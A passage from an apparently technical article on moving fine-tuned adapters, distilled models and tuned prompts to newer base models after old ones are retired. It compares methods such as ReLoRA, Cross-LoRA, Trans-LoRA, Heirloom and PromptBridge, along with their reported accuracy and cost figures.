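| House numbers | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Textures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |

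Reordering turned losses into small gains. The old fine-tuned models had scored well above 95% on every test except textures. If a fine-tune made for the new model would do equally well, the reordered diff vector kept at most about a tenth of the gain from fine-tuning. On language tasks with CLIP's text encoder, it added 2.5 to 6.5 points. Rinaldi and colleagues did not test a model that generates text.

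The gains may be small partly because separately trained models differ in more than the order of their features. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two vision models with the same architecture but different training data. Images that were similar in one model were also similar in the other, but the activations hardly matched coordinate by coordinate. A rotation brought them much closer. Unlike a reordering, a rotation can turn one old coordinate into a mix of several new ones.

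This comparison could also help a user who can't find out how a successor was trained. Son and colleagues needed only 100 examples to fit their rotation, so the user could run both base models on about that many texts and compare the activations. If the activations hardly match, plain copying will probably fail.

Several newer methods fit such maps or avoid them, usually using a few examples. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) used activations to move a summarization fine-tune between two versions of the language model T5. This raised the new model's score by 36.5% relative to its score without the fine-tune, though in other tests the method still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) skips the search for an order and keeps only the entries of the diff vector that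 agree in sign with the new model's gradients. In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026), Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues measure how fine-tuning changed the old model's activations, then compute new weights that produce a similar change instead of moving the old weights.

### Copying first and training afterwards

A team that still has its labels can use the copied fine-tune as the starting point for new training. Lin and colleagues tried this with every pair of OLMo checkpoints, and on GSM8K it always gave a better final score than ordinary training. One diff vector had lowered the final checkpoint's score to 19.6%, but training from that starting point raised it to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for training without the vector. Part of the advantage may come from training on the same examples twice, once for the old model and once for the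 new, though a team with an old fine-tune has already done the first round.

Xu and colleagues' ReLoRA tries to find a better starting point than a plain copy of the old adapter. It was also developed on simulated updates. The group continued training Llama 3.1 8B in four stages, on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and then news. An old adapter lost accuracy on the updated model but still beat having none. It lost least after the news stage, even though the model had had the most additional training by then, so the kind of new text matters as well as the amount.

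The bare model was easy to beat in these experiments. Xu and colleagues measured 26.2% for the bare Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give. Lin and colleagues got 66.8% from the same model with a different test procedure. The old adapter probably helped partly by making the model answer in the expected format, which a good prompt might also have done.

ReLoRA builds its starting point from two ingredients:

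starting adapter = α × (change in the base model) + β × (old adapter)

Xu and colleagues subtract the old base model from the new one and compress the difference into the format of an adapter. They then add a mixture of this change, weighted by α, and the old fine-tune, weighted by β, to the new base model. With α and β both at 1, accuracy on 20News, a test of sorting messages into 20 topics, was 35.6%. With α = 0.6 and β = 1.9, it was 77.2%. A similar adjustment raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.4% to 73.4%. Xu and colleagues treat setting both weights to 1 as the naive method, but this may not be the same as plain copying. The new base model already contains the change once, so a plain copy would correspond to α = 0 and β = 1.

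The best β was between 1.4 and 1.9 for all 18 combinations of task and update, so strengthening the old adapter helped in every case. Anyone who copies an adapter can try this with very little work, by multiplying BA by a constant and testing a few values.

ReLoRA chooses α and β in 20 trials on 512 examples and then trains the adapter. A penalty keeps the adapter close to its starting point at first and later becomes much weaker. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, while training from scratch took 71 hours. The claim that recovery can be up to 8.9 times as fast comes from this comparison. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's other timings, in which the complete process from scratch took less than 47 hours on the same task.

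The total time over all six tasks is a safer basis for planning. ReLoRA was 2.3 times as fast as training from scratch, including the search for α and β, and copying the old adapter and then training was 1.9 times as fast. Average accuracy was 88.8% from scratch, 89.2% with copying and training, and 89.9% with ReLoRA. Most of the time saved therefore comes from reusing the old adapter, and ReLoRA adds a little more speed and accuracy.

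### What 2,000 adapters cost

These savings matter most to companies that serve many customers from one base model. Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters, each of which takes about 4 hours to train on an Nvidia A100 GPU:

2,000 adapters × 4 GPU-hours = 8,000 GPU-hours

That is eleven months on one GPU, or a little over three days on a hundred. If the average speedups held, copying and then training would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, and ReLoRA about 3,400. At the rate Khan and colleagues measured, merging all the adapters without training would take about 17 GPU-hours.

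The total depends heavily on the assumed 4 hours. Gu and colleagues needed 14 to 24 GPU-hours for each of their commonsense adapters, and at that rate 2,000 adapters would take 28,000 to 48,000 GPU-hours. None of these figures includes testing. A provider that copies 2,000 adapters has to test every one, since one adapter can work and another fail on the same pair of base models. For the shop, with one adapter, copying would save about 2 of the 4 GPU-hours, and setting up ReLoRA could easily take longer than that.

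### Whether to copy, train briefly or retrain

Whatever the release notes say about the new model's origin, the shop should begin by scoring it on held-back cases, both bare and with the copied adapter. If it also tries a few values of β, it should choose among them on a separate set of examples. The results then suggest what to do:

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The bare new model, with a good prompt, matches the old system | Drop the fine-tune |
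| The copied adapter matches the old system on every type of case | Copy |
| The copied adapter beats the bare model but falls short of the old system, and the labels exist | Copy, then train briefly |
| The copied adapter is no better than the bare model, or the new model was trained afresh, and the labels exist | Retrain |
| The labels are gone, but the copied adapter beats the bare model | Copy for now, and collect new labels |

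The scores should be broken down by type of case, such as refunds, address changes and handovers to a person for the shop, because an average can hide a failure like the one on BoolQ. Training "briefly" means stopping once the score on a separate validation set no longer improves. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 20News and MMLU, this took a few hundred training steps. With only one or two adapters, it is reasonable to run the full training from both starting points and keep the better result.

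The worst case is when the new model was trained from scratch and the labels are no longer available. Re-basin is the only method described here that needs no labels or other examples, but its gains on CLIP were too small for it to replace a working fine-tune. Distillation is the better choice in this case, as long as the old model still runs.

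## Moving a fine-tune to a model with a different architecture

When a new generation changes the architecture, the old adapter no longer loads. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24, of which 18 use linear attention and lack the query, key and value matrices that the old adapter adjusted. The vocabulary of numbered tokens that the model uses to read and write text also grows from 151,936 to 248,320, and the same text is assigned different numbers.

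Even a seemingly small change in architecture can make a fine-tune hard to transfer. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini both have 32 layers of the same width, but Phi-4-mini organises its attention heads differently. Chen and colleagues copied the parts of their film-tagging adapters whose shapes still matched into Phi-4-mini. This changed only 107 of its 2,555 answers and raised accuracy by 0.3 points, whereas a general tagging adapter made for Phi-4-mini raised it by 17 points.

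There are three ways to carry the fine-tune over, and each requires the user to have kept something different:

| Method | How it works | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight mapping | Converts the old adapter's numbers to fit the new model's matrices | The adapter and the weights of both base models |
| Distillation | Trains a new adapter to reproduce the old system's outputs | The old system in working order, and some inputs |
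| Retraining | Trains a new adapter on the correct answers | Labelled examples |

### Converting the old weights

Weight mapping needs no examples at all. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits any weight matrix into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are directions in its output. For each pair, Σ holds one number that measures how strongly W turns that input direction into that output direction. A truncated decomposition keeps only the strongest pairs.

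Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed a special adapter around this decomposition. Training leaves U and V alone and adjusts only the strengths of, for example, the 320 strongest pairs. The adapter can amplify or weaken what the base model already computes, but it can't add new directions. To move its correction ΔW, the method projects it onto the new model's directions, Uₜ and Vₜ:

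new correction = UₜUₜᵀ ΔW VₜVₜᵀ

The projection removes any part of the correction that lies outside those directions. If the new matrix is square and uses every direction, nothing lies outside them, so the formula copies the correction unchanged.

LoRA-X can't help a user whose ordinary adapter already exists. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, extended the idea to ordinary adapters and to language models from different families. Their method has three steps:

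1. Decompose each old weight matrix and its counterpart in the new model, and keep the 320 strongest directions of each.
2. Find the linear maps that best turn the old directions into the new ones.
3. Project the old adapter's correction onto the aligned directions and add the result to the new model.

The whole conversion took about six minutes on one V100 GPU. But a perfect fit in the second step is no evidence that the matched directions do the same job in both models, because a linear map can turn any set of independent directions exactly into any other set of the same size. A wrong match can make the results much worse. In an experiment with LoRA-X, applying the change learned for each old direction to the new direction of the same rank gave an image-quality score of 0.124, compared with 0.307 for the projection.

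The published formula for the third step multiplies matrices whose sizes match only if the old and new layers have the same dimensions, so anyone who implements it for models of different widths has to add a further conversion. The procedure also skips every old matrix that has no counterpart in the new model, which would leave most of Qwen3.5's attention layers without a correction.

### How much survives the conversion

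Xia and colleagues moved adapters between four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They also trained an adapter directly on each target. These are the average accuracies over the four targets:

| Test | Bare | Mapped adapter | Adapter trained on the target | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 103% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 | Trained gain too small |
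| Science with common sense (OpenBookQA) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 17% |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 54.8 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 2% |

Across all 16 combinations of model and test, the mapped adapters added 0.5 points on average and the trained ones 0.8. Nearly four fifths of the mapped adapters' gain came from two results, ARC-Challenge on Llama and on Gemma. In four combinations, the model scored the same with the mapped adapter as without it, which suggests that the adapter changed very few answers. On HellaSwag, the mapped adapters added almost nothing, while the trained ones added 1.4 points.

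Even these shares probably overstate how well the method works, because the trained adapters are a weak baseline. Three of the 16 made their model worse. Xia and colleagues report an average relative gain of 0.85% from mapping, close to the 0.98% from training, but the individual scores average 0.67% for mapping and 1.32% for training.

The evidence for LoRA-X comes mainly from image generators. Farhadzadeh and colleagues transferred a LoRA-X adapter to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they had pruned and retrained, and it scored slightly better than one trained directly on that version. An ordinary rank-32 adapter, projected in the same way, lost 22% of its score. Both transfers were between closely related models, and the researchers leave transfer between architecture families to future work.

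Tests by other groups have gone badly. Chen and colleagues tried LoRASuite, another published mapping method, on the Phi upgrade. With the mapped adapters, the new model tagged 8.9% of films correctly, compared with 26.3% with no adapter and 57.0% for the old personal model. LoRASuite is meant to include some fine-tuning after the mapping, so the group also trained the mapped adapters on up to 100 labelled films. This raised accuracy to 26.2%, while the same training starting from a general tagging adapter reached 57.7%.

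LoRASuite's released code doesn't support these two models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own from its equations. To find the fault, they mapped one user's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini onto Phi-3.5-mini itself, which should change nothing. Accuracy fell by 25.8 points. They attribute the drop to a formula that multiplies by the transpose of a weight matrix where only an inverse would cancel the matrix out. On the real upgrade, this formula made the attention corrections in the first layer 610 times as large. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this formula on this pair of models than against mapping in general. Mapping an adapter onto its own base model is a quick way to check such code.

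*Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) tested ProLoRA, a successor to LoRA-X that accepts ordinary adapters, and both adapters in the test lost much of their effect. This study and the one by Chen and colleagues each propose a competing method, so neither is a neutral test, but no independent result here favors mapping.

### Distillation with made-up inputs

Distillation uses only the old model's answers, so it doesn't matter how the two networks store what they have learned. The difficulty is finding suitable inputs when the original ones are gone.

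Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, have the new model write them:

1. While the training data is still available, train a discriminator, a second adapter that learns to tell real task inputs from synthetic ones. Keep it along with five real examples.
2. When the base model changes, ask the new model to write more inputs like those five.
3. Discard the inputs that the discriminator recognises as synthetic, until the remaining set is as large as the original one.
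4. Let the old model answer them, and train the new adapter on its answers.

The group moved adapters from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B and compared several sources of inputs on 27 reasoning tasks. The old adapters had averaged 43.3%.

| Inputs for distillation | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
| None (no adapter) | 37.9 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.3 |
| The five real examples alone | 39.8 |
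| Synthetic inputs, unfiltered | 42.0 |
| Synthetic inputs, filtered | 43.4 |

The synthetic inputs provide most of the gain, and the filter adds 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues later tried a similar filter on film tagging and found a difference of only 0.0 to 0.6 points. So a user who never trained a discriminator can still try this method.

Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the new model with the transferred adapter did at least as well as both the old model with its adapter and the new model alone. They did not compare it with an adapter trained for the new model on real data, which would be a higher standard. Distillation also helps little when the new model is much stronger than the old one. On general knowledge, the old Llama adapters scored 45.9%, while Gemma 7B scored 60.5% without an adapter. Distillation raised Gemma's score to 61.2% at most.

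Synthetic inputs can also be wrong in ways that a filter misses. For a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, the new model wrote questions with the right form but no correct answer among the options. Showing it 15 real examples instead of five improved the result by 13%. Somebody should read a sample of the generated inputs before training on them.

### Comparing answers across vocabularies

The old model's probabilities contain more information than its top answer. A film may be mostly a dark comedy but also rather violent, and the probabilities for each tag reflect this. Standard distillation trains the new model to match the old one's probabilities for every possible next token. This doesn't work directly between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, because their lists of probabilities have different lengths and the same position in each list refers to different text.

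*Heirloom*, the system that Chen and colleagues built, compares only the labels that the task allows. For an input x and a label ℓ, each model computes

p(ℓ | x) = exp z(x, ℓ) / Σ exp z(x, ℓ′)

Here z(x, ℓ) is the model's raw score for the first token of the label, and the sum runs over all the labels ℓ′. Each model looks up that token in its own vocabulary. For film tags, both end up with 15 probabilities in the same order. Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones:

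loss = Σ p_old(ℓ | x) × log( p_old(ℓ | x) / p_new(ℓ | x) )

Suppose the shop uses a fine-tuned model to sort messages into refunds, deliveries and other questions. For one message, the old model gives these labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new model gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss, with natural logarithms, is 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.3 × log 0.75 + 0.1 × log 0.5, or about 0.09. It is zero when the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one.

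This works only if the labels begin with different tokens in each vocabulary. When some labels share a first token, Heirloom uses the first position where they differ. Matching all the probabilities raised accuracy on film tagging by 1.8 to 3.3 points compared with training on the old model's top label alone. For open-ended answers such as headlines, the old model writes an answer and the new model trains on that text, which any vocabulary can represent.

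### Film tags, ratings and headlines

Chen and colleagues tested Heirloom on histories from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization. They used 19 people who tagged films, 100 who rated products and ten who wrote headlines. The film-tagging tests cover three changes of generation:

| Accuracy on film tags | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
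| Old personal model | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with a general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Distilled on the user's own films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Distilled on public film descriptions | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Distilled on descriptions by the new model | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Retrained on the user's labels | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

Starting over with a general adapter lowered scores by 15.4 and 12.1 points on the two Qwen upgrades. Distillation on the user's films, without their tags, recovered all of that loss and came within 1.7 points of retraining with the tags. Distillation without any of the user's films scored at most 2.2 points below the old model.

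The user's own films work best partly because the old model was trained on them and memorized many of the tags. A user who has lost the labels but kept the inputs can therefore recover many of them by running the old model on those inputs. The personal adapter matters, because when the teacher was the old base model with only a general adapter, the result was 10.6 to 15.0 points worse than the old personal model.

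Distilled and retrained adapters also make different mistakes. On the first Qwen upgrade, the distilled adapters failed 14% of the cases that the old model had got right, compared with 21% for the retrained ones. The figures were 13% and 17% on Phi, and 15% for both on the other Qwen upgrade. Retraining corrects more of the old model's errors, which distillation tends to preserve. A team most concerned about new mistakes might prefer distillation even when it has the labels.

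The film histories were short enough for Heirloom's limit of 128 inputs to cover everything for most users. Product ratings were a harder test, with 450 training reviews for each person:

| Product ratings, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old personal model | 73.8 |
| New model with a general adapter | 64.0 |
| Distilled on 128 reviews | 72.9 |
| Retrained on 128 reviews with labels | 73.8 |
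| Distilled on all 450 reviews | 74.5 |
| Retrained on all 450 reviews with labels | 75.1 |

Discarding most of the reviews hurt performance more than discarding the labels did. With no stored reviews, the source of the inputs mattered much more than it had for films. For the first 20 users, distillation on other people's reviews ended 0.9 points below the old model, while distillation on reviews the new model wrote ended 4.8 points below it.

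Headlines gave the weakest results. The score measures how much of the user's own headline appears in the same order in the model's headline. On both Qwen upgrades, distillation on 512 articles recovered about 61% of what retraining gained over a general adapter. A generated headline is only one example of what the old model might have written, so it carries less information than a full set of label probabilities. Retraining also had more articles to learn from, up to 1,000 for each user.

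These results are good evidence that distillation can work across a real change of architecture. They are less informative about long use, because the histories had no usable dates and the group split them at random. A user's tastes may change between the training data and the upgrade. The experiments also cover only one upgrade at a time, so they don't show whether errors build up when each model learns from the last. But Wang and colleagues tried two transfers in a row, from Llama 2 7B to 13B and then to Gemma 7B, and found no decline.

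### The refresh with the same architecture

Heirloom also helps when the old adapter still loads. On the refreshed version of Qwen3-4B, distillation reached 58.1%, almost the same as retraining and 6.5 points better than copying the old adapter. Of the questions the old model answered correctly, the distilled adapters got 13% wrong, compared with 23% for the copied adapters and 17% for the retrained ones.

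Using the copied adapter as a starting point didn't help either, and lowered final accuracy by 1.0 points for retraining and 5.1 points for distillation. Xu and colleagues did find that starting from an old adapter made training faster and slightly better, but their alternative was an untrained adapter. Chen and colleagues could start from a general tagging adapter already trained on the new model, which is probably the better starting point when one exists.

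### Distillation on a phone

Chen and colleagues designed Heirloom for phones, where personal data should stay on the device and two base models may not fit in memory together. The phone first runs the old model on the stored inputs and saves its probabilities, which take up only 30 bytes per film. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains the adapter.

On a OnePlus 15, moving the adapter of a user with 83 stored films (the median) from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Retraining with labels took 10 minutes and about 5% of the battery, because it needed two passes over the data instead of eight. Distillation on 512 public descriptions took more than two hours and an estimated 60% of the battery. Any of these can finish while the phone charges overnight.

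The measured 38 minutes don't include choosing the number of training passes. If the phone has to choose by testing several numbers, the same move takes 71 minutes, and the version with public descriptions takes nearly 15 hours. For film tags from stored inputs, a fixed eight passes did about as well, so the phone can skip the search in that case.

### Retraining and reusing the old adapter

Retraining gave the highest average accuracy in nearly all of these comparisons, but only after Chen and colleagues tuned its settings for the new model. On the upgrade to Qwen3.5-4B, the old settings gave 53.8% accuracy, five points below the old model. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its old value, with the same number of passes, raised accuracy to 61.2%. A team that gets a poor result from its old training script should try lower learning rates before blaming the new model.

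If no general adapter exists, the old adapter may still offer a better start than random numbers. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, built a bridge between the two models for this purpose. They ran the same texts through both models and recorded the vectors that entered each layer. They then fitted a matrix M that turns the new model's vectors into approximations of the old ones:

x_old ≈ M x_new

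In the example with two features in the opposite order, M would swap (1, 3) back to (3, 1), and the old adapter would again read the right feature. GRAFT adds the correction BAMx to the layer's output. Training on the new task then changes A and B while M stays fixed. After training, multiplying A by M gives an ordinary adapter, so the bridge adds no computation when the model runs. The group fitted the bridge on 461 short texts, and the same bridge works for every adapter that moves between the same two models.

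On ten text tasks, average accuracy was 83.3% with GRAFT and 82.2% from a random start, after the same number of training passes. On individual tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of 4.6 points. Some of the average gain may come from adapter size, because the old adapters had ranks up to 128 while the new ones always had rank 16.

GRAFT is also a limited test of changing architecture, because it moves adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version that also accepts images and has a closely matching language part. The bridge corrects the input to A but leaves B unchanged, so B's output must still suit the new layer. On the Phi upgrade, Chen and colleagues started retraining from the matching parts of the old adapter, without a bridge, and the result was 4.5 points lower than when they started from a general adapter. Dinh and colleagues leave transfer between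 less closely related models as an open question.

### Choosing a method

Weight mapping is useful in fewer cases than its modest requirements suggest. It needs the old base model's weights, and anyone who has those can usually run the old model and distil it instead. Mapping saves the cost of training, which could matter to a provider with thousands of adapters, but the results so far don't justify relying on it without testing each adapter.

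| What the user still has | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Retrain, with new training settings |
| Inputs without labels, and the old system | Distil on those inputs |
| The old system only | Distil on public or generated inputs |
| The adapter and both models' weights, but no budget for training | Map the weights, and compare with the bare model |
| Neither labels nor the old system | Collect new labels |

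Customers can't use mapping with closed models, because they never have the weight matrices to decompose. They can't use GRAFT's bridge either, because it requires the vectors inside both models. Distillation requires only the old model's answers, which customers can collect through the API until the shutdown date and use to train an open-weight model.

The old model's terms may forbid using its outputs to train a new one. OpenAI's terms of use have barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, though it isn't clear whether that would cover a shop's support agent. Open-weight models can carry similar restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its outputs to improve any other large language model. The shop should check the current terms for its old model before generating thousands of answers, and ask the provider in writing if the wording is unclear.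 Training on real conversations with replies by the shop's own staff avoids this problem and doesn't pass on the old model's unwanted traits.

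## Moving tuned prompts

A tuned prompt will run on any language model, and many developers apparently replace the model without changing anything else. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced retired models. Only 8% of the matched code changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Whether keeping the old prompt hurt an application depends on how closely the prompt was fitted to the old model.

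### How a prompt comes to fit one model

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, describe an optimizer called GRACE, which works in a loop:

1. Run the model on training examples with the current prompt, and sort its answers into right and wrong.
2. Give a second model three successes and three failures, and have it revise the prompt to correct the failures while preserving what worked.
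3. Score the revised prompt on separate validation examples, and keep it only if the score improves.
4. After five rejections in a row, shorten the prompt and make its most specific instructions more general.

On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, up to 80 rounds of this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 66.2% to 94.2%.

A prompt optimizer proposes instructions based on the model's errors and keeps those that improve its score. An instruction against a mistake the model never makes won't raise the score, so the optimizer leaves it out, even if another model would need it. An engineer who adds a rule after each bad answer also fits the prompt to the model, but more slowly. A prompt tuned either way can therefore contain unnecessary rules and lack necessary ones when it is moved to a new model.

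A tuned prompt is partly fitted to the examples used to tune it, rather than to the model. Shi and colleagues observe that prompts pick up details of individual cases as optimization continues, and that these details eventually stop helping even the original model.

### Why the studies disagree

In three experiments, researchers tuned prompts for one model and ran them unchanged on others, with mixed results. The transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average in *Surrogate Fidelity* but raised it by 1.3 points in tests by Faisal and colleagues. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 31 of 49 transfers raised the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

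These results conflict less than they seem to, because a count of gains and an average measure different things. The results of Faisal and colleagues for each programming task show how far the two can diverge:

| Task | Gain from own prompt | Gain from another model's prompt | Share kept | Transfers that helped / hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | 6.0 | 4.4 | 73% | 48 / 9 |
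| Writing code | 3.6 | 2.7 | 75% | 34 / 9 |
| Finding an input that gives a known output | 3.5 | −0.7 | −20% | 32 / 25 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | Own gain too small | 34 / 25 |

On the last two tasks, most transfers helped, but the average effect was negative because the losses were larger than the gains. There could be a similar pattern behind the chess result.

The table also shows that the task matters a lot. The same four small models, tuned by the same method, kept about three quarters of the gain on two tasks and none on the others. Faisal and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that a borrowed prompt works when both models fail on the same questions, and found the opposite. Borrowed prompts corrected 21% of the failures that the two models shared, but 47% of those that only the recipient made. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because questions that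 both models fail are probably harder, and because the models answered with some randomness, so a second attempt would have corrected some failures with any prompt.

The starting prompt matters too. The chess experiment started from one sentence telling the model to find the best move, plus instructions on the answer format. Almost any sound advice about chess could improve on that. *Surrogate Fidelity* used a test of logical inference whose starting prompt already explained the three possible answers, and its optimizer ran for only 20 steps. The optimizer probably had less general advice left to find, so more of what it found may have been specific to one model.

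Neither experiment measures individual pairs of models precisely. With a borrowed prompt, the models in *Surrogate Fidelity* changed about 38 of their 400 answers. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance could easily move the score by 1.5 points. The average over 110 pairs is more reliable, although all the pairs share the same questions and eleven prompts. The chess researchers chose each model's best prompt by its score on the test puzzles and then measured transfer on the same puzzles, which may make the transfers look slightly better than they are.

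### Instructions, examples and formats

Some parts of a tuned prompt seem to move better than others. *APO-DD* (2026), which studies how to separate overlapping conversations in a group chat, tuned the task instructions and how the prompt formats the chat for Qwen3.5-9B. Both changes helped Qwen. On Gemma-4-12B, the tuned instructions still beat the starting prompt in every case where tuning had changed them, but the tuned formats mostly did worse than the starting prompt.

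The chess prompts only loosely fit this pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, whose chosen prompt harmed most of the other models, got its best results from prompts that were 78% worked examples. The only prompt that helped all seven others came from Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves and so can't make formatting errors. Its optimizer may have produced more general chess advice because correcting the answer format couldn't improve results. That prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% DeepSeek averaged with its own best optimizer.

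A prompt tuned for one model can also lower another model's score by far more than that model's own tuned prompt raises it. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar, trying about a hundred candidates for each model. The score combines the share of corrections that are right with the share of errors found, and gives more weight to the first. Qwen3-8B's own tuned prompt raised its score from 50.7 to 52.3. With a prompt tuned for Gemini, it scored 23.6 because it missed most of the errors. Some of the drop may come from the test conditions, since Qwen works best with five texts at a time and the main comparison used fifteen. The same Gemini prompt raised a Claude model's score from 57.6 to 58.4.

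Moves within one family of models may be safer. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a system trained to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised the scores of the smaller Flash-Lite by 5.0 points and the larger Pro by 7.5 on a single task, matching brackets. But *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even within a family, so these moves still need testing.

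### PromptBridge

A company with hundreds of prompts may not want to tune each one again. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning once how prompts for the old model differ from prompts for the new one, then using those differences to adapt the rest.

They call the problem "model drifting", meaning the performance gap between a prompt tuned for another model and the new model's own best prompt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own. When GPT-5 used Llama's best prompt, the gap was only 2.4 points. GPT-5, the stronger model, was apparently less sensitive to the prompt, though its 97% score also left little room for prompts to make a difference.

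PromptBridge has four steps:

1. Choose a few calibration tasks similar to the real work.
2. Tune a prompt on each task for the old model and another for the new model.
3. Have a strong model, here GPT-5, compare each pair and write a description of how the prompts differ.
4. Give GPT-5 this description and an old prompt for another task, and have it write a version for the new model.

The group built its own optimizer, MAP-RPE, for the second step. It works much like GRACE but develops several separate populations of prompts so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. The other tasks need no test data, because the method never scores their prompts while writing them. But the old model must still be running for the second step, unless the company already has tuned prompts for it.

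The group moved prompts from GPT-4o to three other models. These are average accuracies over five programming benchmarks:

| Prompt | o3 | o4-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | 63.5 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| Rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5 prompt optimizer | 62.7 | 67.8 | 40.6 |
| Rewritten by PromptBridge | 69.0 | 70.7 | 42.6 |
| Tuned again with GEPA | 66.2 | 69.2 | – |
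| Tuned again with MAP-RPE | 69.8 | 68.0 | – |

PromptBridge beat the unchanged prompt by about 5.5 points on every model. It also beat GEPA, a widely used optimizer, even though GEPA could tune on 50 questions from each test. The comparison with OpenAI's prompt optimizer suggests that the learned description matters and that a strong model's rewrite wouldn't do as well without it. PromptBridge roughly tied with the group's own optimizer, scoring 0.8 points lower on o3 and 2.6 points higher on o4-mini. Its main advantage over careful tuning is therefore that it saves work.

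The first row is weaker evidence of what a tuned prompt loses when it moves, because Wang and colleagues write that its GPT-4o prompt can also be viewed as a default prompt. If nobody tuned it to GPT-4o, the 5.5 points measure what tuning adds on the new model. Their test of command-line agents is more relevant. A prompt tuned for GPT-4o raised that model's accuracy from 15% to 18.75%, but on o3 it did no better than the default. These percentages fit a test of 80 tasks, in which case the tuning gained three tasks. The paper's headline gains of 27% and 39% are relative to low scores on hard agent tasks, so they look larger than the gains in the table.

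PromptBridge did not always help. When only the planning agent in a four-agent system was moved from GPT-4o to Llama, the system solved 92.1% of HumanEval with the old planning prompt and 87.2% with the converted one. For the shop, which has one prompt and a good test set, retuning the prompt is simpler than building a set of calibration tasks.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt can't go through this process, because it contains no words to rewrite. Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. A soft prompt supplies vectors of the same length directly, and training adjusts them until that model gives better answers.

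If the new model's embeddings have a different length, the old vectors don't fit. Even if they fit, they can fail as an adapter does when its features have changed order. A vector that was close to "refund" in the old model may be close to "delivery" in the new one.

One way around this is to replace each vector with the nearest word and move the words to the new model. *DP-OPT* (2023) found that this lost 6.9% of accuracy on transfer. The resulting words were probably not a meaningful instruction, and still relied on the old model's embeddings. Prompts that a model had written in ordinary language transferred better.

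*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) complicates this. The researchers trained soft prompts for detecting objects in images and moved them between two Qwen versions, both as raw vectors and as descriptions written by the original model. The raw vectors beat the descriptions on 18 of 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average. The descriptions evidently left out some of what the vectors had captured.

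Even so, the raw vectors are not a good choice. They scored only 0.8 points higher on average than using no trained prompt, with an average gain of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and an average loss of 3.1 on the other seven. These results are better than the failure that *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* reports, perhaps because the two models here were closely related.

The alternative is to learn a conversion between the two embedding spaces. PUMA, a method from 2026, does this for services that store a soft prompt for each user. It trains a small adapter on a selected group of users, then uses it to convert everyone's prompts. The reported results are at least as good as those from retraining every prompt, with up to 98% less computation. That is attractive for a service with many thousands of users, but someone with a single soft prompt and the original examples can just retrain it.

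### Which lines of a prompt to keep

Most companies have prompts in words, and here the question is which lines still belong. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, studied this at Amazon with prompts that extract product attributes, such as a shirt's color, from catalog entries. They divide a prompt into three parts:

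- **meaning**: what each attribute is and the rules for labelling it
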